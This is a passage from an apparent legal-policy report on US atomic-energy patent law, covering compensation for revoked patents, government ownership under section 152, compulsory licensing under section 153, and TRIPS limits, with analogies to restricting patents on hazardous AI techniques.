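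Turchetti, citing Segrè's memoirs, notes that the Commission first tried to get the rights for nothing. In 1955 it paid each inventor $100,000, which Wellerstein thinks was far less than the patents would have brought in a commercial market. The university's president promptly wrote to the inventors that the Regents were pleased to hear they planned to donate much of the money. Segrè later wrote that the inventors gave the president nothing and that he must have been disappointed.

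An eighth of the Fermi settlement was $37,500 before tax, so each plutonium inventor received well over twice as much as each member of Fermi's group. The value of the inventions does not easily explain this difference, because the plutonium bomb needed both a reactor to make the plutonium and a chemical process to extract it.

Turchetti writes that the Board compensated only these two groups, for $700,000 in total, and rejected all other claims. However, *Incentives & Awards* also lists a settlement over Dunning and Booth's basic patents on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. *Incentives & Awards* is probably right, since it was counting the Board's own cases. If the Fermi and plutonium claims were among its four major settlements, the other two, including gaseous diffusion, came to less than $300,000 in total, far less than the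 government spent on a single model of valve for its diffusion plants.

### Pricing an invention with one lawful buyer

A court can usually value a patent by looking at what companies pay to use similar inventions. After 1946 there were few such deals, because only the government could own fissionable material or make atomic weapons. Patent owners still lost something of value, because the Act also ended their right to demand compensation when the government used their inventions. Their loss was at least what the government would otherwise have owed.

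How much it would have owed is harder to say. In a case about land for a hydroelectric plant, the U.S. Supreme Court held that just compensation under the Constitution covers the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. On that principle, the military value of the bomb should not raise the price of a patent used to build it. Section 157 is less strict, because it requires the Commission to consider how the invention was used.

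Bush seems to have wanted a figure in between. He told Giannini's side in 1946 that he would not support them if they were hoping for something like 5 per cent of the value of production at the Hanford plutonium works. Turchetti finds the eventual payments tiny compared with the roughly $20 billion that foreign governments spent on American nuclear products in the decade after 1953, and notes that prewar contracts had promised inventors at least 5 per cent of revenue. This comparison probably exaggerates what the inventors lost, because Fermi's patent expired in 1957 and those sales depended on many other inventions.

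Judges discussed compensation most fully in a case about valves. James Hobbs, a mechanical engineer, joined the project in 1943 as a part-time consultant on the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and repeatedly refused to sign over his patent rights. He designed two kinds of valve that were tight enough for the plant's corrosive gas. In 1956 he applied for just compensation. The Board dismissed his claim, reasoning that the government had taken nothing from him because it already had a "shop right", the free licence an employer gets when an employee invents something using the employer's time and tools.

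The Fifth Circuit's *James C. Hobbs v. United States of America, Atomic Energy Commission* (1967) rejected this reasoning. The court held that the Act compensates owners for losing their rights, not just for the government's use of their inventions. Even if the government could use the valves for free, Hobbs could have sold licences to private companies that the Commission allowed to build production equipment, and that limited market had some value. The factors in the Act could reduce his payment but could not by themselves cancel it. The court found that the government had no shop right in any case, because Hobbs worked for a contractor and had always made clear that he was keeping his patents.

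The court also interpreted "federally financed research" narrowly, so work on a federal project did not automatically count as research. The idea for the main valve had come to Hobbs suddenly one night in a Chicago hotel room, and turning it into a working valve had cost the government very little.

None of this settled how much Hobbs should be paid. According to the Fifth Circuit's *James C. Hobbs v. United States of America, Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the government bought $6 million worth of the main valve from its original maker, the Crane Company, and $19 million worth of versions from other companies. A royalty of 1 per cent on Crane's valves alone would have been $60,000, and 5 per cent on the full $25 million would have been $1.25 million. The Board thought the other companies' versions did not infringe the patent. It also proposed to value Hobbs's contribution and subtract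 what the government had spent on materials and on other people's work on the invention, which could have left him with very little.

In 1971 the court rejected Hobbs's claim on the main valve because the valve had been on sale for more than a year before he applied for a patent. The sale was Crane's wartime contract to supply valves to the government. That sale made the patent invalid, so the Act had taken nothing from him.

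Secrecy made it even harder for inventors to prove what they were owed. Lavender told the Senate in 1946 that an inventor who refused the government's offer could not get the facts needed to prove a claim in court. Boskey, the lawyer who opposed Fermi's claim, acknowledged that the Commission's lawyers could see all the relevant information while the applicant was largely "working in the dark". Inventors also could not sell to another buyer or stop the government from using what it already had. The settlements are therefore better evidence of the inventors' weak bargaining position than of their inventions' value.

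### What this would mean for AI patents

A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by barring only future patents on hazardous AI techniques, because their inventors would have no existing patents to lose. Pending applications would be harder to handle. Hobbs had only applications when the 1946 Act became law, and the Fifth Circuit still treated them as rights that might be worth a great deal. A careful legislature would specify what happens to pending applications.

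Revoking existing AI patents would probably cost much more than revoking atomic ones did. Private companies use AI techniques and could lawfully license them to one another, so patent owners could cite real prices. If the legislature also prohibited the technique, the lawful market would disappear, and the parties would have to argue about whether to base compensation on the patent's value before or after the ban.

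### The Board today

By the mid-1970s the Board had little left to do. *Incentives & Awards* notes that the major wartime claims were settled, most atomic information was no longer secret, and private companies had taken over much of the research on power reactors.

Some claimants came forward late. The Seventh Circuit's *Anderson v. United States Atomic Energy Com'n* (1963) concerned a 1958 application for an award, which the Board had dismissed because the right to the award dated from August 1946. The Dutch company Philips, which held the European rights to Fermi's process, asked for about $20 million after it heard of the 1953 settlement. In *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963), the D.C. Circuit refused to let the Commission use a "technicality" to avoid its responsibility. The Fifth Circuit later called both courts' approach to time limits rather liberal.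 According to Turchetti, Philips never received any money.

Congress never abolished the Board, which is now part of the Department of Energy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Patent Compensation Board Regulations* (1981), as amended in 2012, the Secretary of Energy appoints a panel of three and may do so for a single case. The panel can decide on royalties, awards and compensation for secrecy orders that the department requested. Just compensation for revoked patents is no longer mentioned in the rules, although section 157 still provides for it. The omission makes little practical difference because the six-year period for claims over the patents revoked in 1946 ended long ago. The inventor of a device useful only in an atomic bomb can still report it to the department and apply for an award.

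## Government ownership of inventions made under atomic contracts

James Hobbs, the valve designer, could seek compensation because he had refused to sign over his rights while working for a government contractor. His refusal would probably have made no difference under section 152 of the 1954 Act. Nuclear inventions made under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission (now the Department of Energy) belong to the government from the start, unless it waives its claim.

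### What section 152 covers

The U.S. Code sets two conditions for government ownership. The invention must be "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy", the same phrase that defines the general duty to report. The inventor must also have "made or conceived" it under a "contract, subcontract, or arrangement" with the Commission or for its benefit. Either one is enough, so a company that thinks of a new reactor valve before signing a contract but first builds it under the contract can lose ownership of the invention to the government.

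Section 152 applies whether or not the Commission spent any money, so a company that pays for its own experiments in a government laboratory can lose the rights to its inventions. This rule makes more sense for atomic energy than for most fields, because in 1954 the government could offer secret information and nuclear material that a company could not buy elsewhere.

Private companies are again paying for nuclear work under government agreements. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance describes a Department of Energy program for testing advanced reactors that the private sector proposes and funds. *Standard Nuclear executes OTA with DOE* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that a fuel producer announced an agreement putting key parts of its operations under the department's oversight. The word "arrangement" is broad enough to cover such agreements, but their terms, or the separate law that authorises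 them, may let the company own the inventions.

### The sworn statement and the 90-day window

Before the USPTO can grant a patent on a nuclear invention, the applicant must state under oath how the invention came about and whether it arose under a Commission contract. This applies even to inventors who have never dealt with the government. The statement is due with the application or within 30 days of the USPTO's request, but it isn't required if the Department of Energy has already determined its rights in the invention.

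When the application is otherwise ready for approval, the USPTO sends it to the department with the statement. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, the department then has 90 days to direct the USPTO to issue the patent to the department, which holds it for the United States. If it does not, the USPTO may issue the patent to the applicant.

An applicant who denies having made the invention under a contract has 30 days to request a hearing before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the USPTO. Either side can appeal to a federal court. If the sworn statement contains important falsehoods, the department can later have the patent transferred to itself, even if it originally raised no objection.

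The government can get a patent this way only if the invention is "otherwise patentable". If a contractor invents a bomb part that has no other use, the government owns the invention but cannot patent it.

### The radiation drugs in *Piper*

In *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals had to decide whether a drug could be "useful in" producing or using atomic energy. James Piper and his colleagues at the Southern Research Institute developed the drug during their work on compounds to protect the body from radiation, under a contract with the US Army. Some mice injected with the compounds survived doses of radiation that killed every untreated mouse within 30 days. The patent application, filed in December 1968, suggested giving the drugs to X-ray patients, people on the fringes of a nuclear explosion and space travellers.

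The Commission directed the Patent Office to issue the patent to the government, and the office's Board of Patent Interferences upheld this. The board reasoned that because the drugs could protect people who worked with nuclear material, they were "so proximately related" to that work that section 152 covered them. Nobody disputed that the Army contract was for the Commission's benefit, so the appeal was only about the meaning of "useful".

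Judge Miller, who later wrote the *Brueckner* opinion, ruled for the inventors. He pointed out that a broad reading could cover the nuts and bolts of any general-purpose machine in a nuclear plant, which he thought absurd. He also relied on President Eisenhower's request to expand the area open to private patents. He found that the drugs had no "essential or fundamental" connection with producing atomic energy. The Commission's lawyer had conceded that production was the same whether or not the workers had taken them.

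Chief Judge Markey agreed with the result but wanted to limit the decision to these drugs. He wrote that the drugs worked only inside the bodies of mice or people and had no role in producing or using atomic energy. The Commission's lawyer had also admitted that section 152 would not cover a tranquilliser, even if nervous workers could not do their jobs without it.

Judge Rich dissented, and he had the better argument about the statute. In section 151, Congress made the change Eisenhower wanted. Section 152 governs who owns a patent, so reading it broadly does not make anything unpatentable. Rich also noted that Congress had used narrower words elsewhere in the chapter, such as "of primary importance" in section 153, and could have used them in section 152. And if an invention had to change how a reactor runs to count as useful in atomic energy, even the reactor's radiation shielding would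 not count. The board's test required a close connection with nuclear work, which would have addressed Miller's worry about nuts and bolts reasonably well.

The stakes were lower than the long opinions suggest. Markey noted that the government already had a free licence to use the drugs for all its own purposes. The dispute was over who would control them in private hospitals, clinics and power plants.

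The ruling may matter more for other parts of the Act that use the same phrase. Rich warned that the inventor of a safety device might now be unable to get an award from the Commission. By the same reasoning, that inventor might not have to report the device, and makers of ordinary pumps and valves almost certainly would not have to report theirs.

### What the Bayh-Dole Act changed

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 reversed the default of government ownership for many contractors. Under 35 U.S.C. § 202, a non-profit organisation or small business may choose to keep the inventions it makes with federal research money. Congress wanted companies to bring more of these inventions to market. The Act takes priority over section 152, so a university that invents a reactor control with a Department of Energy grant can normally own the patent. Under the Act, the Southern Research Institute, a non-profit,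 would probably not have had to fight for its patent.

The Act has no general exception for nuclear or weapons research. It allows a funding agreement to withhold ownership in four situations:

- The contractor is based abroad, has no place of business in the United States or is under a foreign government's control.
- The agency finds "exceptional circumstances" in which withholding ownership would better serve the Act's aims.
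- An intelligence agency finds it necessary to protect its activities.
- The contractor runs a government-owned Department of Energy facility that is mainly for naval nuclear propulsion or weapons programs.

The exception for naval and weapons facilities covers only inventions made under those two programs (U.S. Code, 2011). If a non-profit ran a weapons laboratory and its staff invented a better solar cell in an unrelated energy program, the non-profit could keep ownership of it. The exception also does not cover a small company that makes weapons parts in its own workshop. To own that company's inventions, the department would have to rely on another exception, such as the one for exceptional circumstances.

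This part of the Bayh-Dole Act does not cover large companies, and it does not cover agreements that involve no federal money, even if the contractor is small. A small reactor company with a federal grant can therefore have a stronger claim to its inventions than one that pays for everything itself. The table shows who owns an invention if the department grants no waiver.

| Inventor's employer | How the invention came about | Owner without a waiver |
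|---|---|---|
| Large company | Nuclear work under a department contract | Government |
| Small business or non-profit | Nuclear work with federal research money | Employer, if it chooses, unless the agreement uses an exception |
| Small business or non-profit | Nuclear work under a department arrangement without federal money | Government |
| Any | Work without a government contract or arrangement | Inventor or employer |

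### How the department waives its claim

The Department of Energy's *Patent Waiver Regulation* (1996) provides for three kinds of waiver. An advance waiver covers inventions that a contractor may later make, and the contractor should normally request it before signing the contract or within 30 days afterwards. A waiver for an identified invention covers one that already exists. A class waiver covers a group of people or inventions, and the department usually starts the process itself.

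Officials must decide whether a waiver would best serve the United States and the public. They consider, among other things, how much the contractor has invested, how the waiver would affect competition and whether the work is useful in atomic energy. The four general aims in the Department of Energy's *Patent Waivers Overview* are making the benefits of research available quickly, promoting commercial use, encouraging private companies to take part and protecting competition, rather than slowing the spread of a dangerous technology.

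For inventions made under weapons, naval propulsion and other atomic defence contracts, officials must also consider whether a waiver would compromise national security or release sensitive information. They have 150 days to decide once the request is complete, but the contractor does not get the waiver automatically if officials miss the deadline.

A waiver usually comes with conditions. Under one class waiver from the Department of Energy (2022), the government keeps a licence to use the inventions, and companies must manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. The government also keeps "march-in rights", which let it require licences for other companies in certain cases, for example if the owner fails to bring an invention into use.

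The department controls inventions in some fields more strictly. *Patent rights* (2024), its contract clause for companies that run its laboratories, requires the company to assign inventions to the government unless it has a waiver. Even a company with a general waiver needs specific permission to own inventions in uranium enrichment, the storage and disposal of civilian high-level nuclear waste and spent fuel, or classified and sensitive national security technology. It also needs approval before publishing anything about those inventions. The department can add to these fields without the company's consent.

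A presidential order of April 2025 required energy agencies to make many of their regulations expire unless officials extended them. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on 29 May, would have taken effect in July and ended the department's patent waiver rules a year later. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving objections, but an identical proposal was still pending. If the waiver rules expired, section 152 would still give the government its contractors' inventions, but contractors would lose the established procedure for asking to keep them.

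### Control through ownership

Suppose a large company working under a department contract invents a cheaper way to enrich uranium. If the department takes the patent and grants no waiver, it can license one closely supervised plant and sue anyone else who uses the method, including a rival who invented it independently. If enrichment methods were still unpatentable, as they were under the 1946 Act, the government could stop the rival only through other powers, such as enrichment licences or the criminal law.

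This control lasts only as long as the patent, and only in countries where the government has obtained one. Issuing a patent also makes the method public, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign weapons program. The government could keep the method secret instead, but then it would have no issued patent to enforce.

The larger gap, as in the wartime patent program, is work done without a government contract. Silex Systems developed its laser enrichment process privately, so the government restricted it through classification rather than ownership. In 1961 Congress narrowed section 152 by removing words that had extended it to other relationships with the Commission. A company that wants to keep ownership of an invention can try to finish it before signing a government contract.

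This gap would be much wider for AI, because private companies pay for much of the most advanced work and do it on computers they own or rent. A rule like section 152 would not give the government a training method developed this way. It would cover methods that companies develop under government contracts, but existing law already covers some of those. *42 USC 5908* also lets the government own inventions from the department's non-nuclear research contracts, or waive its rights to them.

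Congress could extend government ownership to AI companies that receive help other than money, such as time on a national laboratory's supercomputer or access to classified test data. Section 152 is a precedent because it applies even when the government spends nothing. But a company with a valuable method might then turn down the help. If the help included safety testing by government experts, the government could know less about the method and still not own it.

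## Compulsory licences for atomic patents

A company that invents a better reactor fuel with its own money can own and patent the invention. Section 153 leaves such a patent valid but, to prevent monopolies, lets the government license competitors to use the invention for a royalty if the invention is important enough.

### Two ways to get a licence

The U.S. Code provides two routes to a licence. In the first, the Atomic Energy Commission declares a patent "affected with the public interest". It must offer the owner a hearing and find both that the invention is "of primary importance" in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, and that licensing it is of primary importance to the Act's purposes. The declaration licenses the Commission itself. Anyone else must apply, and gets a licence if the invention is of primary importance to work that the Act authorises them to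 do. Under the 1946 Act, a declaration automatically licensed everyone who already had the Commission's permission for such work.

In the second route, the person who wants to use the patent starts the process. Applicants must already hold or be seeking permission for their nuclear work, such as a licence to run a reactor or handle radioactive material, or be doing research authorised under the Act. They must describe what they tried in order to get a licence from the owner. The Commission must hold a hearing within 60 days, and must grant the licence if it finds that:

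1. the invention is of primary importance in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy
2. licensing it is of primary importance to the applicant's activities
3. those activities are of primary importance to the Act's policies and purposes
4. the applicant cannot get a licence from the owner on reasonable terms

The Act does not define "primary importance". When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy discussed the section in 1959, Representative Chet Holifield gave Fermi's basic patent rights as an example. The Commission's witness described a power company that builds a reactor and later finds that somebody else has patented its fuel elements. If the patent owner refused a licence, an injunction could stop the reactor from supplying a town with electricity.

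Section 154 rules out such an injunction once the company has a section 153 licence. The witness said that the owner lost only one benefit of the patent system, the right to an injunction. This slightly understates the loss, because an owner who cannot threaten to shut down a rival also has much less say over the royalty, which the Commission sets if the two sides cannot agree.

The section did little for the government, which could already use any patent. It mainly helped private companies, but a licence covers only the use described in the application, and any other company needs its own application and hearing. A licence also does not require the patent owner to share unpublished know-how, which a company may need to make the invention work commercially.

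### A temporary power that lasted 25 years

President Eisenhower asked for compulsory licensing "for a limited period" and hoped that enough companies would enter the field within five years to make it unnecessary. The 1954 Act therefore applied compulsory licensing only to patents applied for before September 1959. Congress extended the cut-off date by five years in 1959, 1964, 1969 and 1974. In 1969 the Commission's general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, explained that the Commission had "simply followed" the existing pattern, although he also thought five years was a sensible interval for reviewing the industry.

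The hearings and legislative history in *Incentives & Awards* show that in 1959 the Commission called compulsory licensing a "reserve power" that neither the Commission nor any company had tried to use. Holifield replied that either the section was impractical or nobody had invented anything important enough. The Commission's witness preferred the second explanation, pointing out that the Commission owned many of the substantial patents. The power was still unused in 1964.

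Industry representatives and patent lawyers generally opposed the 1959 extension. A 1964 letter to the committee argued that the section discouraged private enterprise and that removing it would bring more private money into atomic research. The American Public Power Association and an association of rural electric cooperatives wanted to keep the section, presumably because their members expected to buy and run reactors but own few patents on them.

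Holifield argued that because the government had paid for nearly all the research, a company lucky enough to get a research contract could gain a lead over competitors whose taxes had helped pay for it. Representative Jack Westland answered that this argument did not apply to a completely private operation, and that the aviation, steel and chemical industries managed without such a rule. Commissioner James Ramey replied that only about two of the seven companies making nuclear equipment were doing really well.

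Westland had the stronger argument on principle, since section 153 applied whether or not the government had paid for the invention. Ramey's point about competition still gave Congress a reason to keep the section for a young industry. By 1969 the Commission was citing newer technologies, especially the fast breeder reactor, as evidence that parts of the industry were still young, an argument that can justify almost any number of extensions.

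Congress did not extend the section again after 1974, so the cut-off stayed at September 1979. Patents at that time lasted 17 years from grant, so one applied for in August 1979 and granted three years later would have expired in 1999. The only patents that could still be in force are those whose applications the government kept secret for decades. One granted in 2012, for example, would run until 2029. Any such patents probably belong to the government, which doesn't need a compulsory licence.

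The Department of Energy (2014) still had procedures for section 153 licences in its regulations. Section 158 has no similar cut-off date, according to the U.S. Code's *Monopolistic use of patents*. It lets a court order the owner of an atomic patent to license it, but only if the owner intentionally used the patent to break antitrust law, whereas section 153 required no wrongdoing.

### Picker and the gamma camera

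By September 1969 the Picker Corporation, which made medical equipment, had applied to the Commission for a licence to use Hal Anger's patent on the gamma camera. The camera makes images of radioactive material inside a patient's body, which help doctors locate disease. Anger had developed it at the University of California with Commission money.

The Commission once had enough rights to settle the matter itself, because in 1959 Anger had given the government an exclusive licence for atomic energy uses, including the sole right to license others. But the Nuclear-Chicago company would accept only an exclusive licence. In 1962 the Commission accepted that the 1959 licence had been a "mutual error" and replaced it with a non-exclusive one for government purposes. Anger then gave Nuclear-Chicago an exclusive licence, subject to the government's rights.

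Picker later brought out a competing camera, and Anger and Nuclear-Chicago sued it for infringement. Picker denied infringing and argued that the patent was invalid. It also asked the Commission for a free licence because, it said, the government had never validly given up its earlier rights. Failing that, it asked for a licence under section 153. The firm of Bennett Boskey, who had opposed Fermi's compensation claim while working for the Commission, represented Picker.

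According to Picker, the other side wanted $7,500 for each camera, ten times the $750 that Nuclear-Chicago was paying Anger. Picker had offered $1,500. Its camera sold for about $50,000, so the demand was 15 per cent of the price and the offer was 3 per cent. Picker also argued that the patent could cover at most half of the camera's value, which would make the demand about 30 per cent of that half.

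The comparison with $750 is less damning than it looks. Nuclear-Chicago had taken on the camera early, and a licence for Picker would have ended its exclusive position in the civilian market. Still, a 15 per cent royalty would have made it hard for Picker to compete on price, and Picker estimated that civilian uses might be as much as 80 per cent of the total. Picker had a reasonable case on the fourth finding. The first finding was harder, because the Commission had to decide whether a medical camera was of primary importance in the use of atomic energy generally, or only in nuclear medicine.

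The Commission could have spared Picker much of this dispute by attaching conditions when it gave up its rights. A Commission official told the committee in 1969 that if the Commission were releasing such an invention at that time, it might require the owner by contract to license it to other companies.

### Hewlett-Packard and the nickel-63 detector

Hewlett-Packard applied for a compulsory licence in 1975, after losing an infringement case. It made instruments that separate and identify the chemicals in a sample, such as pesticide residues in crops and pollutants in fish. Some contained a detector in which radioactive nickel-63 ionises a gas, releasing electrons. Certain chemicals capture these electrons, and the drop in electric current shows how much of those chemicals is present. Tracor, a Texas company, owned a patent on a version of the detector that worked at high temperatures.

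In *Tracor, Inc. v. Hewlett-Packard Co.* (1975), the 7th Circuit agreed with the trial court that using nickel-63 in such a detector was not obvious. The patent was therefore valid, and Hewlett-Packard faced a permanent injunction. It offered Tracor $40 for each instrument sold since the patent was granted, the same royalty that five other companies were paying. When several discussions in July 1975 produced no agreement, Hewlett-Packard applied for a compulsory licence, which would have protected it from the injunction under section 154.

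The five existing licences were strong evidence of a reasonable price, and under section 153 the terms should generally be no less fair than those for similar licensees. But Hewlett-Packard had fought the patent in court, while the others had agreed to pay. If a company can challenge a patent, lose, and then get the same terms as everyone else, it has little reason to take a licence early.

Hewlett-Packard would also have had trouble showing "primary importance", which is a narrower test than "useful in". The detector used atomic energy in the Act's broad sense, unlike the radiation drugs in *Piper*, but a pesticide detector has little in common with the reactors whose patents Congress had discussed.

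*Incentives & Awards* reproduces both applications but reports no decision on either, so their outcomes are unclear. The study was examining whether the government needed more powers of this kind, so it would probably have mentioned a licence if Picker had received one. Picker and its opponents may have settled, or the court case may have made the application unnecessary. Hewlett-Packard's application was still recent when the study appeared.

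### The Clean Air Act's narrower clause

In 1969 the Commission told the Joint Committee that it knew of nothing like section 153 in any other American industry, although compulsory licences were common abroad. Congress created a similar power a year later, in the Clean Air Amendments of 1970. The amendments set strict emission limits, and the Senate committee recognised that many companies were too small to develop pollution controls themselves. If a competitor owned the only workable control and refused to license it, a company might be unable to obey the law.

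The Senate wanted to let the Act's administrator order licences for patents, trade secrets and know-how. The House bill had no such clause. The compromise between the two chambers covered only patents and left the decision to a federal court. The Attorney General must first certify that a company needs the patent to meet the emission limits, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the lack of a licence may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

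The Clean Air clause requires evidence of harm to competition, which section 153 does not, and it involves both the Attorney General and a judge. But it replaces section 153's vague test of primary importance with a more practical test of whether the company can comply with the law without the patent.

Finnegan (1977), in *The Folly of Compulsory Licensing*, found no evidence that the clause had increased the licensing of pollution controls. He was a patent lawyer arguing against compulsory licences in the energy field, but nobody seems to have produced better evidence for the other side. In 1975 Congress considered a similar clause for advanced car technology and dropped it before passing the bill.

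### Could an unused power still work?

The Commission argued that section 153 might have a "salutary effect" merely by existing. An owner who knows the government can order a licence may offer one voluntarily, so the government does not need to use the power. In 1964 a Commission lawyer, Roland Anderson, said that, as far as he knew, no owner of an atomic patent had refused to license another manufacturer. He added that the Commission did not necessarily know what companies had tried to arrange among themselves.

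The apparent lack of refusals has other explanations. By then the Commission owned about 3,300 patents and had granted more than a thousand licences, so companies could use a great deal of technology without asking a private owner. The large electrical manufacturers also often licensed patents to each other cheaply, though the Commission pointed out in 1969 that this practice did not necessarily help a company with no patents to offer in exchange.

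The threat of a compulsory licence did not always work. In the disputes over the camera and the detector, Nuclear-Chicago and Tracor held out against rivals who could apply for one under section 153. They may have believed that their patents were not important enough for the section to apply, or that the government would be reluctant to use a power it had long left unused. The threat was probably most effective for central reactor patents, where an applicant had a good chance of winning.

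Antitrust cases are a useful comparison because courts required the companies to offer licences. Finnegan cites a Senate survey of 81 defendants ordered to license patents for reasonable royalties. In 31 cases no licences followed, but where the parties had fought to a judgment instead of settling, licences followed in 11 of 12. Finnegan suggests that companies are more willing to go to court over valuable patents. Compulsory licences therefore seem able to widen access when competitors want the invention.

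Compulsory licences may also discourage patents. Finnegan reports that companies subject to compulsory licensing orders patented about 20 per cent less afterwards. He acknowledges that the companies may have cut research, stopped patenting trivial inventions or kept more trade secrets. The distant threat of an order under section 153 would presumably have had a smaller effect than an actual order.

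### Licensing a hazardous technique

A legislature might want to avoid wider access to a hazardous AI technique. A patent owner who refuses to license a dangerous method, for whatever reason, limits its lawful use. A compulsory licence would remove that limit, and denying the patent would remove it for everyone, without a royalty.

Section 153 avoids part of this problem by limiting patent licences to people whose nuclear work the government authorises under other parts of the Act. The Commission could therefore widen access to a reactor patent without letting unauthorised people build a reactor. Congress has not created a comparable licence for AI developers. Without one, the agency granting patent licences would have to judge whether each applicant could use the technique safely, or leave safety out of the decision.

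Compulsory licensing makes more sense for inventions that reduce a hazard. In 1959 the Joint Committee's staff raised the example of a company that had applied for a patent on a safety device developed for its own reactors, which a second company also wanted to use. Anderson replied that anyone could use the device until the patent was granted, and that companies often negotiated licences in the meantime. After the grant, the owner could have refused a licence, and section 153 might then have helped the second company.

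The same could happen with a patented method for detecting when someone is using an AI model to plan an attack. If the law required AI companies to have such a safeguard, the Clean Air Act would be a better model than section 153, because a company could get a licence by showing that it had no other reasonable way to comply. World trade law would also set conditions on the licence.

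## World trade rules on excluding a field of technology

A country that orders a compulsory licence for an AI safeguard must follow Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization agreement that sets minimum rules for patents and other intellectual property. The applicant must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. Officials must consider each case on its merits, and the patent owner must receive adequate payment and be able to ask for an independent review. The limits are tighter for semiconductor technology, where a compulsory licence may only serve public non-commercial use or remedy a practice that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. A safeguard built into an AI chip could therefore be harder to license this way than one written in software.

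Refusing the patent altogether is harder to justify than licensing it. The refused inventor can't bring a case at the WTO, because only governments can. But another government that won such a case could ask for permission to retaliate, for instance with higher tariffs, if the law stayed in place.

### Patents in all fields of technology

Article 27.1 requires countries to offer patents on products and processes "in all fields of technology", as long as the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial application. Countries must also grant patents, and let owners enjoy them, without discriminating by field of technology, place of invention or whether the product is imported.

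A categorical exclusion breaks the first rule unless some other part of TRIPS allows it. *Patents*, a commentary from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), also interprets the article to mean that no field may be excluded.

The United States would find it difficult to argue that a part for an atomic bomb has no "industrial application". A footnote to the article lets countries treat that phrase as a synonym for "useful", and section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act counts use in a weapon as a use.

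TRIPS does not define "invention", which gives countries more room. A country can decide that a mathematical formula is not an invention, and US law already refuses patents on abstract ideas. This keeps some AI techniques out of the patent system, but the test is how abstract the claim is, regardless of how dangerous the technique is. A legislature that declared only dangerous algorithms to be non-inventions would in effect still be excluding a class of inventions.

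### When different treatment is discrimination

The main ruling on the second rule is *Canada – Pharmaceutical Patents*, which a WTO panel decided in 2000. The European Communities had challenged two exceptions in Canadian patent law. One let competitors use a patented product to prepare applications for marketing approval, and the other let them make and stockpile it during the last six months of the patent.

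The discrimination claim concerned the first exception, which the Europeans said harmed only owners of drug patents. Canada replied that the ban on discrimination did not apply to exceptions. The WTO panel disagreed, reasoning that taking a right away from one field is as discriminatory as never granting it. The panel thought the ban was plausibly meant to stop governments from confining exceptions to industries where most patent owners are foreign.

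The panel, however, understood discrimination to mean an unjustified disadvantage, whether it comes from a law's wording or its effects, so not every difference in treatment counts. Article 27 therefore allows "bona fide exceptions" for problems that arise only with certain products.

Canada won on this point. Its exception applied to any product that needed marketing approval, and a maker of medical devices had relied on it in court. Canadian legislators had talked only about medicines, but the panel did not think this proved a discriminatory purpose, so long as the wider coverage was not a sham. Canada lost on the separate issue of stockpiling because competitors could make unlimited quantities, which left the patent owner with no protection against manufacture in those six months.

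This ruling gives a patent bar only limited support. Canada had granted the patents and then limited the owners' rights, whereas a bar refuses the patent and so breaks the first rule in Article 27.1, which does not mention discrimination. A country with a good reason for treating AI differently from other fields would have an answer to a charge of discrimination, but it would still be breaking that first rule. The panel also left open, in a footnote, whether a country can ever justify a measure confined to one field of technology.

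The ruling is more useful for section 151(b), under which an owner gets a patent but no rights over the invention's use in atomic weapons. Article 30 of TRIPS requires such an exception to be limited, and it must not unreasonably conflict with normal exploitation of the patent or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The Canadian panel held that an exception must be limited in its effect on each patent, so affecting only one industry is not enough. The owner of a patent on a vacuum pump would lose little under section 151(b), because most pumps go to ordinary factories. A private owner of Donald Hornig's bomb switch would have lost nearly the whole market in 1945.

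### Exclusions that TRIPS allows

Article 27.3 lists some things that countries may refuse to patent: medical methods for diagnosing or treating people and animals; plants and animals other than micro-organisms; and essentially biological ways of producing plants and animals. The list is closed, and neither nuclear technology nor AI is on it. A country might be able to refuse a patent on an AI method for diagnosing cancer, but only because it is a diagnostic method.

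The list also limits which living things Congress can exclude from patenting. The Supreme Court said in *Chakrabarty* that Congress could exclude genetically engineered organisms, but that was before TRIPS existed. A general exclusion of engineered bacteria would now need some other justification, because Article 27.3 expressly leaves micro-organisms patentable.

Article 27.2 is more promising. It lets a country exclude an invention from patenting if it must prevent the invention's commercial exploitation within its territory to protect morality or *ordre public*, a French legal term close to public order and safety. These grounds include protecting life and health and avoiding serious damage to the environment. The country may not exclude the invention merely because its own law prohibits the exploitation.

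To exclude an invention from patenting, a country must be able to show that keeping it off the market is necessary. It does not have to show that refusing the patent makes anyone safer, which would be very hard to prove. A government that lets companies sell the invention under a permit will struggle to show that nobody should be selling it. Lawyers disagree about whether the country must already have banned the sale. The text does not clearly require a ban, though a panel would surely ask why there wasn't one.

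Under the final condition, a country cannot refuse a patent merely because its own law prohibits using the invention. Suppose a government with a tobacco monopoly bans private cigarette factories to protect its revenue. It cannot refuse a patent on a cigarette machine on the basis of that ban alone. It would need a separate reason, such as health, and its own cigarette sales would undermine that one.

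### Who decides what security requires

If neither of these provisions fits, a country can turn to the security exceptions in Article 73. In the text given by IPPT's *Article 73*, no country has to furnish information if it considers the disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This suits secrecy orders better than a patent bar. A country may also take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, if the action falls into one of three groups:

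- it relates to fissionable materials or the materials they come from
- it relates to the traffic in arms, or to other goods and materials that supply a military establishment
- the country takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations

Oke (2021) notes that Article 73 mirrors the security exceptions in the WTO's agreements on goods and services. The wording on goods dates from the 1940s, which helps explain why fissionable materials have their own clause and no later technology does. Because the texts are similar, rulings on one are a good guide to the others.

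The words "it considers" seem to let each government judge for itself. Russia read them that way in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, where Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia argued that the panel could not review its security measures, and the United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the matter was for Russia alone to decide.

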